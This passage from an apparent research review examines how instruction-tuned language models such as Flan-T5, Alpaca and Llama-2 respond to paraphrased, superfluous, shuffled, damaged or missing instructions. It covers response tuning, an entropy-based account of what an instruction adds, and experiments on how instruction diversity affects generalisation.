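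Much of the loss came from a few datasets. For both Alpaca models, one fact-checking dataset accounted for about three quarters of it. The smaller model fell from 51.4% to 18.1% on that dataset, well below chance for a task with three possible answers. Most of T0++'s loss came from a single dataset, on which it fell from 99.6% to 60.9%. Results also varied more with new instructions. When the larger Flan-T5 had to describe what a line of code does, it averaged 83.6% with observed instructions and 72.9% with new ones. The standard deviation between instructions rose from 1.7 to 22.2 points, so some of the new instructions must have worked well and others very badly.

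Larger models were no less sensitive to wording. Sun and colleagues tested five sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. On the eight BIG-bench question-answering datasets, new wording lowered accuracy by an average of about 2 points at 250 million parameters and about 3 points at 11 billion. The smallest model did slightly better with new wording, but it scored near chance on several of these datasets and so had little accuracy to lose. Sun and colleagues left open whether models above 175 billion parameters would do better.

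### Distance from the training instructions

If a model depends on new instructions resembling those it was trained on, its accuracy should fall as the resemblance weakens. Sun and colleagues measured this resemblance inside the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. For each prompt, they recorded the values in the second-to-last layer as the model produced the first token of its answer. They then calculated the straight-line distance between each new instruction's values and those of the nearest observed instruction.

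| Tasks | Average distance | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 19.8 | −0.5 |
| BIG-bench, two-way classification | 25.3 | −2.0 |
| BIG-bench, classification with more labels | 26.1 | −2.8 |
| BIG-bench, question answering | 37.9 | −3.4 |

Across the four groups, greater distance always goes with a greater loss. But four averages are very little evidence, and the groups differ in other ways. For example, MMLU's questions all have the same form, and the students wrote general question-answering instructions for it. A finer-grained analysis found only a weak relationship, with a slope of −0.2 and a p-value of 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The distance is also hard to interpret because the second-to-last layer is close to the output, so its contents depend partly on the answer the model is about to give. A new instruction that leads to a different answer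 will therefore tend to produce a larger distance, whether or not the instruction was unfamiliar to the model.

### A worked example and a proposed repair

Putting one solved example in the prompt might help a model that doesn't recognise an instruction, since the example also conveys the task. Sun and colleagues report that this slightly reduced sensitivity to new wording, but the results for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 are mixed. The drop in performance from new wording disappeared on MMLU and shrank from 2.0 points to 0.8 on two-way classification. But it grew from 3.1 points to 3.9 on the seven question-answering datasets tested with and without the example, and from 2.8 to 5.0 on classification with more labels. The experiment used only the first item in each dataset as its example. In the later version, with more examples, Sun and colleagues found a slight average benefit that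 depended heavily on the examples chosen.

Their proposed fix leaves the model unchanged and adds a short series of trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, before the input. They used GPT-4 to paraphrase instructions from the fine-tuning data, then trained the vectors to bring the model's output probabilities for a paraphrase closer to those for the original. On BIG-bench tasks with new wording, this raised the score of the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 from 51.9% to 53.7% and that of the smaller Alpaca from 42.9% to 46.6%. Retraining all of Flan-T5 on the paraphrases without the added vectors reduced its score to 42.3%, so exposure to more wordings was not enough by itself.

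### Adding a single word

Replacing a whole instruction changes its vocabulary, length and layout at once. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) kept a correct instruction and added a phrase that should make no difference: "Answer the following question without generating unrelated text". They replaced "unrelated" with synonyms such as "irrelevant", and "text" with nouns characteristic of the FLAN templates, such as "questions", "hypotheses" and "summaries". Ten adjectives and eight nouns gave 80 versions. As a control, they used seven nouns that were uncharacteristic according to their formula, such as "messages" and "opinions".

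They tested two sizes of Flan-T5 and the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2, which was also tuned on Flan instructions. They used MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult BIG-bench tasks. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the ten adjectives.

| Noun in the added phrase | Flan-T5 3B, MMLU | Flan-T5 11B, MMLU | Flan-UL2, MMLU | Flan-T5 3B, BBH | Flan-T5 11B, BBH | Flan-UL2, BBH |
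|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase added | 47.1 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 33.7 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| "text" | 46.8 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 20.9 |
| Uncharacteristic nouns | 46.9 | 47.7 | 48.8 | 28.6 | 34.1 | 25.0 |
| Characteristic nouns | 46.3 | 46.9 | 37.1 | 27.3 | 30.7 | 16.7 |

In the two Flan-T5 models, most of the loss came from adding the phrase, whichever noun it contained. Scores fell less than a point further with characteristic nouns than with uncharacteristic ones on MMLU, and between one and four points further on BBH. The choice of noun had a large effect only in Flan-UL2, where the difference was 11.7 points on MMLU and 8.3 on BBH, so the evidence for reliance on single words comes mainly from that model.

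The effect of individual nouns on Flan-UL2 varied widely. "Questions" lowered its MMLU score by 35.1 points and "answers" by only 1.2, although both are common in the templates. "Sentences" lowered the score much more than "answers" did, despite being rated less characteristic. The control word "definitions" lowered it by 9.3 points. This seems to be an exception to the explanation, but Suzuki and colleagues point out that the word, though rare in the templates they had analysed, was frequent in a later version of the Flan collection.

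The size of these losses is hard to interpret because of how the answers were scored. With "questions" in the phrase, Flan-UL2 scored about 18% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Suzuki and colleagues accepted only an exact match with the expected answer, so the model may often have printed something other than a bare letter. Sun and colleagues compared only the allowed answers, which would have hidden this kind of failure. The added word could therefore have disrupted the form of the model's answers without affecting its ability to work them out.

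A BBH task about sport gives a more specific example of how wording can affect a model's answers. The task asks whether a statement is plausible, and the correct answer is yes or no. The word "plausible" also appears in the FLAN templates for a task with numbered options, and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 often answered the sports questions with an option number such as "(II)". With the superfluous phrase added, the model answered yes or no more often, and its accuracy rose to about 40%.

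## Models trained on emptied, shuffled or missing instructions

Sun and colleagues altered instructions only after training. Emptying, shuffling or removing instructions before training lets researchers measure how much the instructions add to what a model learns from the rest of its data. In small models, researchers have usually found that instructions add little. But some models fine-tuned on data without instructions also carry out written requests quite well, so instructions can still matter a great deal after training even if they add little during it.

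### Definitions reduced to a list of answers

Kung and Peng used the English part of Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 800 tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples. They fine-tuned the 770-million-parameter T5 on 756 of the tasks and tested it on 119 others, using the same version of the definitions in training and testing.

In one task, the model has to pick the sentence that makes a short story implausible. The original definition explains this at length, while the simplified version is just "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks without a fixed set of answers, such as writing a question about a paragraph, Kung and Peng deleted the definition. Across training sets of 10 to 800 examples per task, models trained on simplified definitions did almost as well as models trained on the originals, on both classification and free-text tasks.

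The model trained with the original definitions scored slightly higher on classification than the other model when the scoring gave credit for overlapping words. Kung and Peng traced some of the difference to a task about what a number in a sentence refers to. For 94% of the test items, the right answer was the label REFERENCE followed by a word from the text, and neither model got any of these exactly right. But the model trained with the original definition predicted REFERENCE 55% of the time, and the other model 4%, so the first earned more partial credit. The word "reference" appears eight times in the definition and the other labels hardly appear, so Kung and Peng suspect that the model was responding to the repetition.

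Performance dropped slightly more for a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, tuned on the same tasks. It got 59.2% of classification items right with the original definitions and 56.6% with the simplified ones. Its word-overlap score on free text fell from 48.8 to 45.8.

However, each prompt also contained worked examples of the task, two for T5 and one for LLaMA. An example that pairs an English sentence with its French translation makes the instruction "Translate this into French" redundant, because the model can work out the task from the example. The experiment therefore shows that the definitions added little when examples were present. It does not show how much they would have helped without examples.

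Kung and Peng then gave each training prompt one example that had the right form but the wrong answer. With 50 or fewer training items per task, this lowered scores very little, and with 200 the models trained on correct examples were only slightly ahead. But wrong examples in the test prompts lowered the score of every model, even those trained with wrong examples or no examples. The model trained on correct examples lost most on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". The models' use of examples in testing therefore probably didn't come from fine-tuning.

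### How much comes from the answer format

Kung and Peng suggest that much of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from learning the answer format. Training on one example per task only brought their model level with guessing, so learning the format could explain nearly all of that gain. It could explain less of the gain from training on 200 examples per task.

Even with 200 examples, models trained on simplified definitions did about as well as those trained on full ones, so the accuracy beyond guessing didn't depend on the full definitions either. It may have come from the worked examples or from practice on related tasks.

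Kung and Peng also restricted their own model's output to the allowed answers, as they did with T0. With ten training examples per task, its accuracy rose from 44.3% to 47.1%, 4.5 points above guessing, compared with almost 9 points for T0. The models probably differed greatly in size, so this doesn't show that T0's training was better than T5's. T0's overall score matches the one Kung and Peng give for its 11-billion-parameter version, which is about 14 times as large as their T5.

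### Which parts of a definition matter

Yin and colleagues used the same collection, and three of them sorted the text of every definition into eight categories, such as descriptions of the input, lists of labels and explanations of what each label means. The team then retrained the models with one kind of content removed at a time and tested them on tasks held out from training. The table gives word-overlap scores out of 100 for two sizes of T5. The last row is for a program that guesses a label on classification tasks and copies the input on free-text tasks.

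| Definition in training and testing | 770M, classification | 3B, classification | 770M, free text | 3B, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60.2 | 70.8 | 38.3 | 41.2 |
| Words shuffled | 57.2 | 64.1 | 36.6 | 37.3 |
| No description of the input | 64.7 | 64.9 | 39.3 | 41.9 |
| No secondary details | 62.0 | 66.7 | 37.9 | 40.6 |
| No label information | 55.1 | 55.3 | 35.2 | 35.5 |
| Only category, reasoning type, domain and labels | 59.3 | 73.4 | 37.7 | 39.2 |
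| None | 53.5 | 55.6 | 36.5 | 36.0 |
| Guessing or copying | 53.4 | 53.4 | 28.9 | 28.9 |

Label information mattered most. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter model did no better on classification than with no definition. Removing the list of labels lowered scores by 15.9 points on tasks whose labels the model hadn't seen in training, but didn't lower them on tasks with familiar labels. Removing the explanations of the labels lowered scores by 6.1 points with new labels and 13.2 with familiar ones. This makes sense because a model trained on many yes-or-no tasks can already answer "yes" or "no", but still needs an explanation of what "yes" means in the current task. These explanations are part of the instruction's meaning, so answer format alone can't account for the results.

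The larger model also benefited more from the rest of the definition. On classification, a full definition raised the 770-million-parameter model's score by 6.7 points and the larger model's by 15.2. Shuffling the words removed a little under half of the gain in both. Without descriptions of the input, the larger model lost 5.9 points on classification, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that these descriptions are unnecessary fits the smaller model better.

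Removing label information lowered the larger model's free-text score from 41.2 to 35.5, although free-text tasks have no labels. Yin and colleagues do not explain this drop. Perhaps a model trained on many definitions without their most useful part learns to rely less on definitions in general.

A summary of the task's category, reasoning type, domain and labels worked about as well as a full definition, and the larger model did better with the summary on classification. The summary is still a short instruction, because a category such as "textual entailment" names the task, so this result doesn't mean that the model could do without instructions.

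Yin and colleagues also shortened the definitions for models trained on the full ones. Their program deleted a phrase whenever doing so did not lower the score on 100 examples of the task. With 41% of the text left, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 53.1 on other examples of the same tasks, up from 50.3. The program kept 80% of the explanations of labels but only about a third of the descriptions of the input. However, it chose each deletion by checking the model's answers, so it was also searching for a prompt that happened to suit that model, which can raise the score even if the model could follow the full definition.

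### Training on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the worked examples as well as the instructions. Ordinary instruction tuning raises p(response | instruction), the probability a model gives to a response given its instruction. Their alternative, response tuning, leaves the instruction blank and raises the probability of the response alone. The model learns what good responses look like without seeing the requests they answer.

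The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and OLMo, on only the responses from LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen request-response pairs. For comparison, they separately tuned the same models on requests and responses for a single narrow task, such as writing poems. All the tuned models then received intact requests. Another language model compared their responses with those of the same base model after normal instruction tuning on LIMA, correcting for length. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won, with 50% meaning that the two were equally good.

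| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA responses only | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School maths problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Response tuning produced models almost as good as the instruction-tuned ones. In a blog post also called *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt recalls expecting a "nonsense model" and running the experiment only to confirm that the method didn't work. Training on narrow tasks was less effective, but every task except chess helped considerably. A model trained only on maths problems usually answered recipe requests with normal-looking recipes, so it wasn't simply copying the kind of response it was trained on.

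Hewitt and colleagues checked several ways in which information about instructions might have leaked into response tuning. The prompts marked the two sides of the conversation with "user" and "assistant" tags, which might have indicated what the model should do. When they replaced these tags with "A" and "B", Llama-2 still won 41.8% of comparisons. Some responses also began by restating the request. After they used GPT-4 to find and rewrite 99 of these, OLMo won 43.3% of comparisons, almost the same as before.

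### What the pretrained model already knows

Hewitt and colleagues suspected that pretrained models already connect requests with suitable responses but assign even higher probability to other text. After a request for a tiramisu recipe, for example, the most probable continuation might be a request for a cake recipe. To test this, they took a request and compared the probability of its own response with that of a good response to another, randomly chosen request. A model that made no connection between requests and responses would assign the higher probability to the matching response in 50% of cases. The pretrained Llama-2 did so in 80.4% and the instruction-tuned version in 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

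Instruction tuning therefore did not improve this ability. The test is fairly easy, though, because a response about tiramisu is probably more likely after any request that mentions tiramisu, whether for a recipe or a history of the dish. Two requests about the same subject would make a stricter test. Differences in length can make the test harder. Long texts have lower probabilities than short ones, so a model may sometimes have favoured the wrong response just because it was shorter.

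A second experiment avoids these problems by adding no training at all. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules that give each possible next token a score *r*, and combined them with the pretrained Llama-2:

p(token) ∝ p<sub>pretrained</sub>(token) × e<sup>*r*</sup>

One rule gradually raises the probability that the response ends. After 100 tokens, it adds 6 to the end marker's score, which multiplies the marker's relative probability by about 400. Another rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of any token already used in the response, which cuts that token's relative probability to 22% of its previous value. The remaining rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it makes "I" and "should" much less likely, because the pretrained model tended to use them in needless refusals.

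With these rules, Llama-2 won 24.4% of comparisons against its instruction-tuned version, up from 2.4% without them. Removing any one rule reduced the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the rules by hand, and many of the responses were mediocre. But none of the rules depends on what the request asks for, so the responses' relevance must have come from the pretrained model.

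It is unclear how the pretrained model acquired this ability. Some developers now include instruction data in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama-2, and it would make the result less surprising. But they got similar results with OLMo, whose developers did not deliberately include instruction data.

### What models lose without training instructions

A model that wins 43% of comparisons may still miss details of a request. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) repeated response tuning with newer models and with responses from three datasets. Human raters accepted 90% of the responses from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and 84% from the 2-billion-parameter version. But on a benchmark that divides each request into separate requirements, response-tuned models met fewer requirements than instruction-tuned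 models. Llama-3.1-8B met 69%, compared with 77% after instruction tuning, and the larger Gemma met 74%, compared with 79%.

One request was for physics questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned Llama wrote suitable questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. A judge of overall quality could easily overlook such mistakes.

An and colleagues also tested whether response tuning could teach a model when to refuse. They added 100 to 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary responses, leaving out the unsafe requests that had prompted the refusals. Each refusal explained the safety rule behind it. The tuned models refused many unsafe requests, approaching the refusal rates of instruction-tuned models, though they needed more refusals in training. They did not refuse harmless requests much more often than the instruction-tuned models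 did. Since the training data never showed which requests to refuse, the models must have learned this from the wording of the refusals and from pretraining.

Missing instructions hurt performance more in another experiment. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on four versions of LIMA with the same responses. The first version had readable instructions that GPT-4 had shortened, the second had random tokens instead, and the third had no instructions. For the fourth, a search program turned each instruction into a jumble that kept some of the original words. People would struggle to read these jumbles, but other language models could recover the original instructions from them. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on questions from existing benchmarks.

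| Training instructions | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7 | 60.5 | 76.0 |
| Jumbled but recoverable | 54.7 | 60.5 | 74.8 |
| Empty | 51.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
| Random tokens | 49.9 | 52.6 | 62.7 |

The largest model lost 13 points when its training instructions were empty but only about one point when they were jumbled, so it seems to have benefited from the information in the instructions even without their grammar. The differences for the smaller models are less certain, because Duan and colleagues do not report variation between training runs and the results on individual benchmarks are erratic. On one set of maths problems, for example, Llama-3-8B scored 38.1% after training with readable instructions and 51.0% after training with empty ones.

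The two studies also disagree about the effect of model size. An and colleagues found a slightly smaller gap between response tuning and instruction tuning in the larger Gemma than in the smaller one, and suggest that more extensive pretraining makes training instructions less necessary. Duan and colleagues found by far the largest gap in their largest model. Some of the difference may be due to scoring, since Duan and colleagues marked answers as right or wrong, whereas An and colleagues compared sizes using overall judgements of quality.

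### Training on partly damaged instructions

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras tested much milder damage. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled about a quarter of the words in an instruction, or deleted only common function words such as "the" and "of". They fine-tuned four models on nearly 123,000 examples and varied the share of damaged instructions from none to all, in both the training and test data.

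The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of the models. "Clean" means that none of the instructions were damaged, and "damaged" means that all of them were. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. On GSM8K and BBH, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Benchmark and test instructions | Qwen-2.5-7B, untuned | Clean training | Damaged training | Llama-3.1-70B, untuned | Clean training | Damaged training |
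|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, clean | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 75.8 | 78.1 | 78.6 |
| MMLU, damaged | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| BBH, clean | 66.7 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 81.8 | 81.7 |
| BBH, damaged | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K, clean | 79.9 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K, damaged | 42.7 | 44.6 | 45.1 | 43.9 | 47.5 | 48.8 |

Damaging the training instructions made almost no difference to scores. Across four models, three benchmarks and two kinds of test, clean and damaged training differed by at most 1.5 points in 22 of 24 comparisons. The other two were both on BBH, where damaged training was 3.2 points better. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the damage discourages models from relying on exact wording, but most of the differences are too small to need an explanation.

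These benchmarks also left little room for the training instructions to improve scores. On the clean tests in the table, no mixture of clean and damaged training instructions changed Qwen-2.5-7B's scores by more than 1.2 points, and every test prompt included worked examples. BBH without written reasoning is a better test because tuning had a large effect on it. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 scored 26.4% untuned, 66.6% after clean training and 67.1% after damaged training. Since the untuned model reached 82.7% when it wrote out its reasoning, much of this gain probably came from learning to give a short answer in the expected form, which the model could pick up from the training responses.

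Even complete shuffling did no clear harm. Alajrami and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on one of the datasets with the words of every instruction in random order. The model scored 62.3% on BBH, compared with 60.9% after normal training, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. On a test that measures how many answers are both true and informative, normal training raised the score from 33.5% to 60.2%, and training on shuffled instructions raised it to 61.3%.

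Damaging the test instructions, by contrast, lowered scores considerably, even for models trained on damaged instructions. Llama-3.1-70B lost 5.8 points on MMLU and 10.9 on BBH. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because on BBH the "instruction" can be the question itself. In one item, the damage changed "Which sentence has the correct adjective order" to "Which sentence has the following adjective order", which made the question unclear, and the model answered incorrectly.

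The GSM8K results for partly damaged test sets look faulty. The untuned Qwen-2.5-7B scored 12.5% with a quarter of the instructions damaged and 42.7% with all of them damaged. It solved about 80% of the problems with clean instructions, so the undamaged three quarters should have given it about 60%. The scores for all four models rise roughly in proportion to the share of damaged instructions, as they would if almost no undamaged items counted as correct. Alajrami and colleagues do not explain this.

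### Why instructions can matter more in use than in training

In Kung and Peng's experiments, removing the task definitions lowered Alpaca's score much more when the model wasn't retrained. When they removed the definitions only from its test prompts, its free-text score fell from 44.4 to 34.8, a loss of 9.6 points. When they fine-tuned one copy with definitions and another without, and tested each on the kind of prompt it was trained on, the scores were 48.7 and 45.7, a difference of 3.0 points. Unfamiliar prompts may explain part of the larger loss, but the copy trained without definitions also had a chance to learn other ways of working out the task.

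The worked examples are probably the main reason why definitions added so little to the small T5 models. Pretraining is the more likely explanation for response tuning, where the model had no examples and had to infer the task from the test request alone. An and colleagues point out that pretraining data often includes question-and-answer threads from sites such as Stack Exchange, so a model can learn how responses relate to requests before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then mainly has to make responses more probable than other continuations, and it can do much of this without any requests in the training data.

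Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, provide broader but less direct support. They instruction-tuned 90 models and found that the tuned models' scores without worked examples correlated with the scores of their pretrained counterparts given examples. Such a correlation would appear if pretraining largely determines which tasks a tuned model can do. But some tasks are easier than others for almost any model, which would also produce a correlation.

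Response tuning should work much worse on a model that has seen few questions and answers in pretraining. OLMo only partly tests this prediction, because its pretraining left out purpose-made instruction data but still included the questions and answers found in ordinary web text.

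## Why an unseen task needs its instruction more than a practised one

A broken instruction does little harm to a model's performance if the rest of the prompt already reveals the task. For a practised task, training may have taught the model to give a certain kind of answer to a certain kind of input. The model has not learned such a link for a new task, so it must get the missing information from the instruction, from worked examples or from a lucky guess. The amount of missing information can be calculated.

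### When the input gives away the task

Suppose every film review in a fine-tuning set has a sentiment label, and every pair of sentences has an entailment label, which records whether the second sentence follows from the first. The answer for the review "The lead actor mumbles through every scene" is always "negative", so a model can learn to give that answer without using the instruction.

Now suppose two tasks use the same reviews equally often. One task is to identify the sentiment, and the other is to identify whether the review is about the acting or the plot. The correct answer for this review is "negative" half the time and "acting" the other half, depending only on the instruction.

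Entropy, written *H*, measures this uncertainty in bits. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*, the entropy is −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, which is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for two equally likely ones. The value of the instruction is the conditional mutual information between the answer *A* and the instruction *L*, given the input *X*:

*I*(*A*; *L* | *X*) = *H*(*A* | *X*) − *H*(*A* | *X*, *L*)

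Here *H*(*A* | *X*) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the input, and *H*(*A* | *X*, *L*) is the uncertainty given the instruction as well. In the first training set both are 0, so the instruction adds 0 bits. In the second, *H*(*A* | *X*) is 1 and *H*(*A* | *X*, *L*) is 0, so it adds 1 bit. This is also the average penalty in training for ignoring the instruction. The usual training loss is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability given to the right answer (up to a constant factor), and a model that ignores the instruction can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half.

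The table works out some cases in between, assuming that the review and the instruction together fix the answer.

| Use of the reviews in training | Value of the instruction, in bits | Best accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 0 | 100% |
| 99% sentiment, 1% topic | 0.08 | 99% |
| 90% sentiment, 10% topic | 0.47 | 90% |
| Half and half, yes-or-no questions that agree on 60% of reviews | 0.4 | 80% |
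| Half and half, different answer words | 1 | 50% |

Sharing inputs between tasks is therefore not enough to make a model use its instructions. The model may still ignore them if one task is so rare that getting it wrong adds little to the training loss, or if the tasks often have the same answer.

*LangForce* (2026), a paper on robot control, rearranges the formula to give an upper limit:

*I*(*A*; *L* | *X*) = *H*(*L* | *X*) − *H*(*L* | *A*, *X*) ≤ *H*(*L* | *X*)

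If the input predicts the instruction perfectly, *H*(*L* | *X*) is 0 and the instruction can't add anything. This limit is loose when one task has many wordings. With ten equally common ways of asking for the sentiment, *H*(*L* | *X*) is 3.3 bits, but the answer is "negative" under all of them. Uncertainty about the task is then a better limit than uncertainty about the wording. *CAST* (2025) makes the same argument without the formula, expecting a model to attend to language when the language adds something about the right action that the observation doesn't. LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, provides a test. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) puts the uncertainty about the task given the scene near zero in all but one LIBERO suite. In *Counterfactual Velocity Steering for World Action Models* (2026), a robot model given another task's instruction still succeeded in 30.4%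 of LIBERO episodes.

A value of 0 bits doesn't prove that a trained model ignores its instructions. In the first training set, the instruction identifies the task as reliably as the input does, so a model could use either and get the same score. Which one it uses may depend on which is easier to learn.

### What is missing for a new task

Suppose a model has practised only classifying the sentiment of film reviews and now has to name a review's topic. Its training has not linked reviews to topics, so it needs the instruction to identify the task. If 16 questions about a review are equally likely and all have different answers, the instruction has to supply 4 bits of information to identify the right one.

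The link learned in practice can also interfere with an unseen task. If the instruction is replaced with gibberish, the model may fall back on classifying sentiment, which it has practised, and print "negative". The ablation then looks harmless if the intended task was sentiment, but the score is zero if it was topic. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so a difference in scores between seen and unseen tasks needn't mean that it relied more on the instruction for one of them.

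*Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025) tested fine-tuning speech models with randomised labels, which keeps a model from learning a fixed link between a recording and an answer. On three test sets the models had not practised, this improved results by 10.1%, 64.3% and 95.3% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The models still scored 54.5% lower on the first set and 21.6% lower on the last than models tuned on the test task itself. Ordinary fine-tuning apparently made the new tasks harder, but random labels may also have helped in other ways, such as by teaching models to pay more attention to the prompt.

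Worked examples can replace an instruction, but only if they rule out other tasks. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the examples "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris", followed by "USA". The answer could be the capital or the largest city, because both fit the examples. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" would rule out the capital.

Tong and colleagues tested this by asking models to name the sport associated with a country. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 got 20.2% right when given eight examples that several rules could explain, and 60.2% when given eight that pointed more clearly to one rule. Going from two ambiguous examples to eight didn't improve accuracy. The two sets of examples named different sports, so they may have differed in more than ambiguity, but the team found the same pattern in modular arithmetic, where they could calculate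 how much each example revealed.

### How many rules a model must practise

In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) tested when small models learn to carry out instructions they haven't practised. Each instruction was a rule for replacing one string of letters with another. For example, the rule "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi", because it changes only the leftmost "iss".

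Zhang and colleagues trained six-layer GPT-2 models from random values, without pretraining. Each prompt contained the string to find, its replacement and the text to change. The training set always had one million examples, but the number of different rules varied, so each rule had about 3,300 examples when there were 300 rules and ten when there were 100,000. They then tested the models on 100,000 examples of rules the models had never seen.

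Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never handled new rules, however many examples each training rule had, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did. The change was sudden, and the paper gives its location as about 400 rules in one passage and about 500 in another.

The redundancy argument doesn't predict this threshold. Every text contained the string that its rule replaced. According to *Only-IF* (2024), a later version of the study, these strings were usually 20 letters long. There are about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> such strings, so another rule's string would almost never appear in a text by chance. If each string belonged to just one rule, a model could recognise it in the text and recall the replacement without reading the rule. The instruction would then add about 0 bits of information, whether there were 300 rules or 100,000.

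A possible explanation is that remembering replacements gets harder as the number of rules grows, while copying the replacement from the prompt is equally hard for any number of rules. Past a certain number, reading the rule would be easier to learn, even though it isn't strictly necessary. Zhang and colleagues offer no theory of the threshold and describe their results as empirical.

A second experiment fits this explanation. Between 10% and 50% of its rules did not apply to their text, as with "iss → art" and "canada", and the model then had to return the text unchanged. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), another version of the study, reports that models trained on too few rules returned every text unchanged when tested on new rules. A model that searched only for strings from its training rules would do the same, since it would never find the new ones. But copying was also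 the most common single response in training, so the models may have defaulted to it. Models trained on more than roughly 400 rules made the replacements correctly.

The threshold also depends on how varied the texts are. In the next experiment, the string to be replaced could occur up to 20 times in a text. The table shows percentage accuracy on new rules for models trained on different numbers of occurrences.

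| Occurrences in training texts | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 71 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 88 |
| 20 | 0 | 7 | 28 | 73 |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0 | 62 | 94 | 94 |

With 500 rules, a mixture of texts raised accuracy from near zero to 62%, so the figure of 400 or 500 does not hold in general. No mixture helped when there were only 200 rules.

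The rules also have to vary. Zhang and colleagues trained some models only on strings with a fixed structure, such as letters repeated in a row ("aaabbbccc"), repeated groups of letters or mirrored groups. Models trained on one structure scored zero on less regular strings, and combining the first two structures didn't help. Combining all three gave high accuracy with 5,000 rules but none with 500.

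Pretrained models can already replace strings, so Zhang and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 the harder task of replacing a word in a sentence and then encrypting the new word by shifting each letter a given number of places in the alphabet. After training on few instructions, it too succeeded only when there was nothing to replace. In *Only-IF*, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model learned to apply algebraic identities, such as *a*<sup>2</sup> − *b*<sup>2</sup> = (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*), to long expressions. It handled new identities better when its 50,000 training examples covered a larger number of identities.

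Wei and colleagues found a similar trend in ordinary language tasks. They held out three clusters of tasks for testing and trained FLAN on one to seven others. Average performance on the test clusters rose as they added training clusters, with no sign of levelling off at seven, although the sentiment cluster contributed very little. Adding clusters also added tasks, so this experiment, unlike the string experiments, can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

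### Damaged definitions of unseen tasks

Gibberish instructions should do the most harm when a task is new and the prompt contains no examples. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, using T5 models that are now several generations old. They tuned the models on Super-NaturalInstructions, which Kung and Peng also used, as did Yin and colleagues, and tested them on 119 unseen English tasks. They corrupted the task definitions only during testing, and ran each test with and without two worked examples.

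The table gives the percentage of answers the 3-billion-parameter model got exactly right in five of the twelve task categories. "Wrong" means the definition of a different task, chosen at random.

| Category | Correct, no examples | Shuffled, no examples | Wrong, no examples | Correct, two examples | Shuffled, two examples | Wrong, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the question be answered? | 49.8 | 20.1 | 2.4 | 63.6 | 59.4 | 53.3 |
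| Cause and effect | 50.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| Type of remark in a dialogue | 43.2 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 57.0 | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Word analogies | 19.7 | 14.2 | 1.8 | 51.8 | 50.5 | 38.2 |
| Entailment | 40.1 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 46.6 | 41.5 | 28.3 |

Without examples, using another task's definition reduced every score to 3% or less. Adding two examples prevented most of this loss on the cause-and-effect task, where the score was only 2.3 points lower than with the correct definition. The examples prevented less of the loss on the task about remarks in dialogue, probably because two examples can't show all the possible labels.

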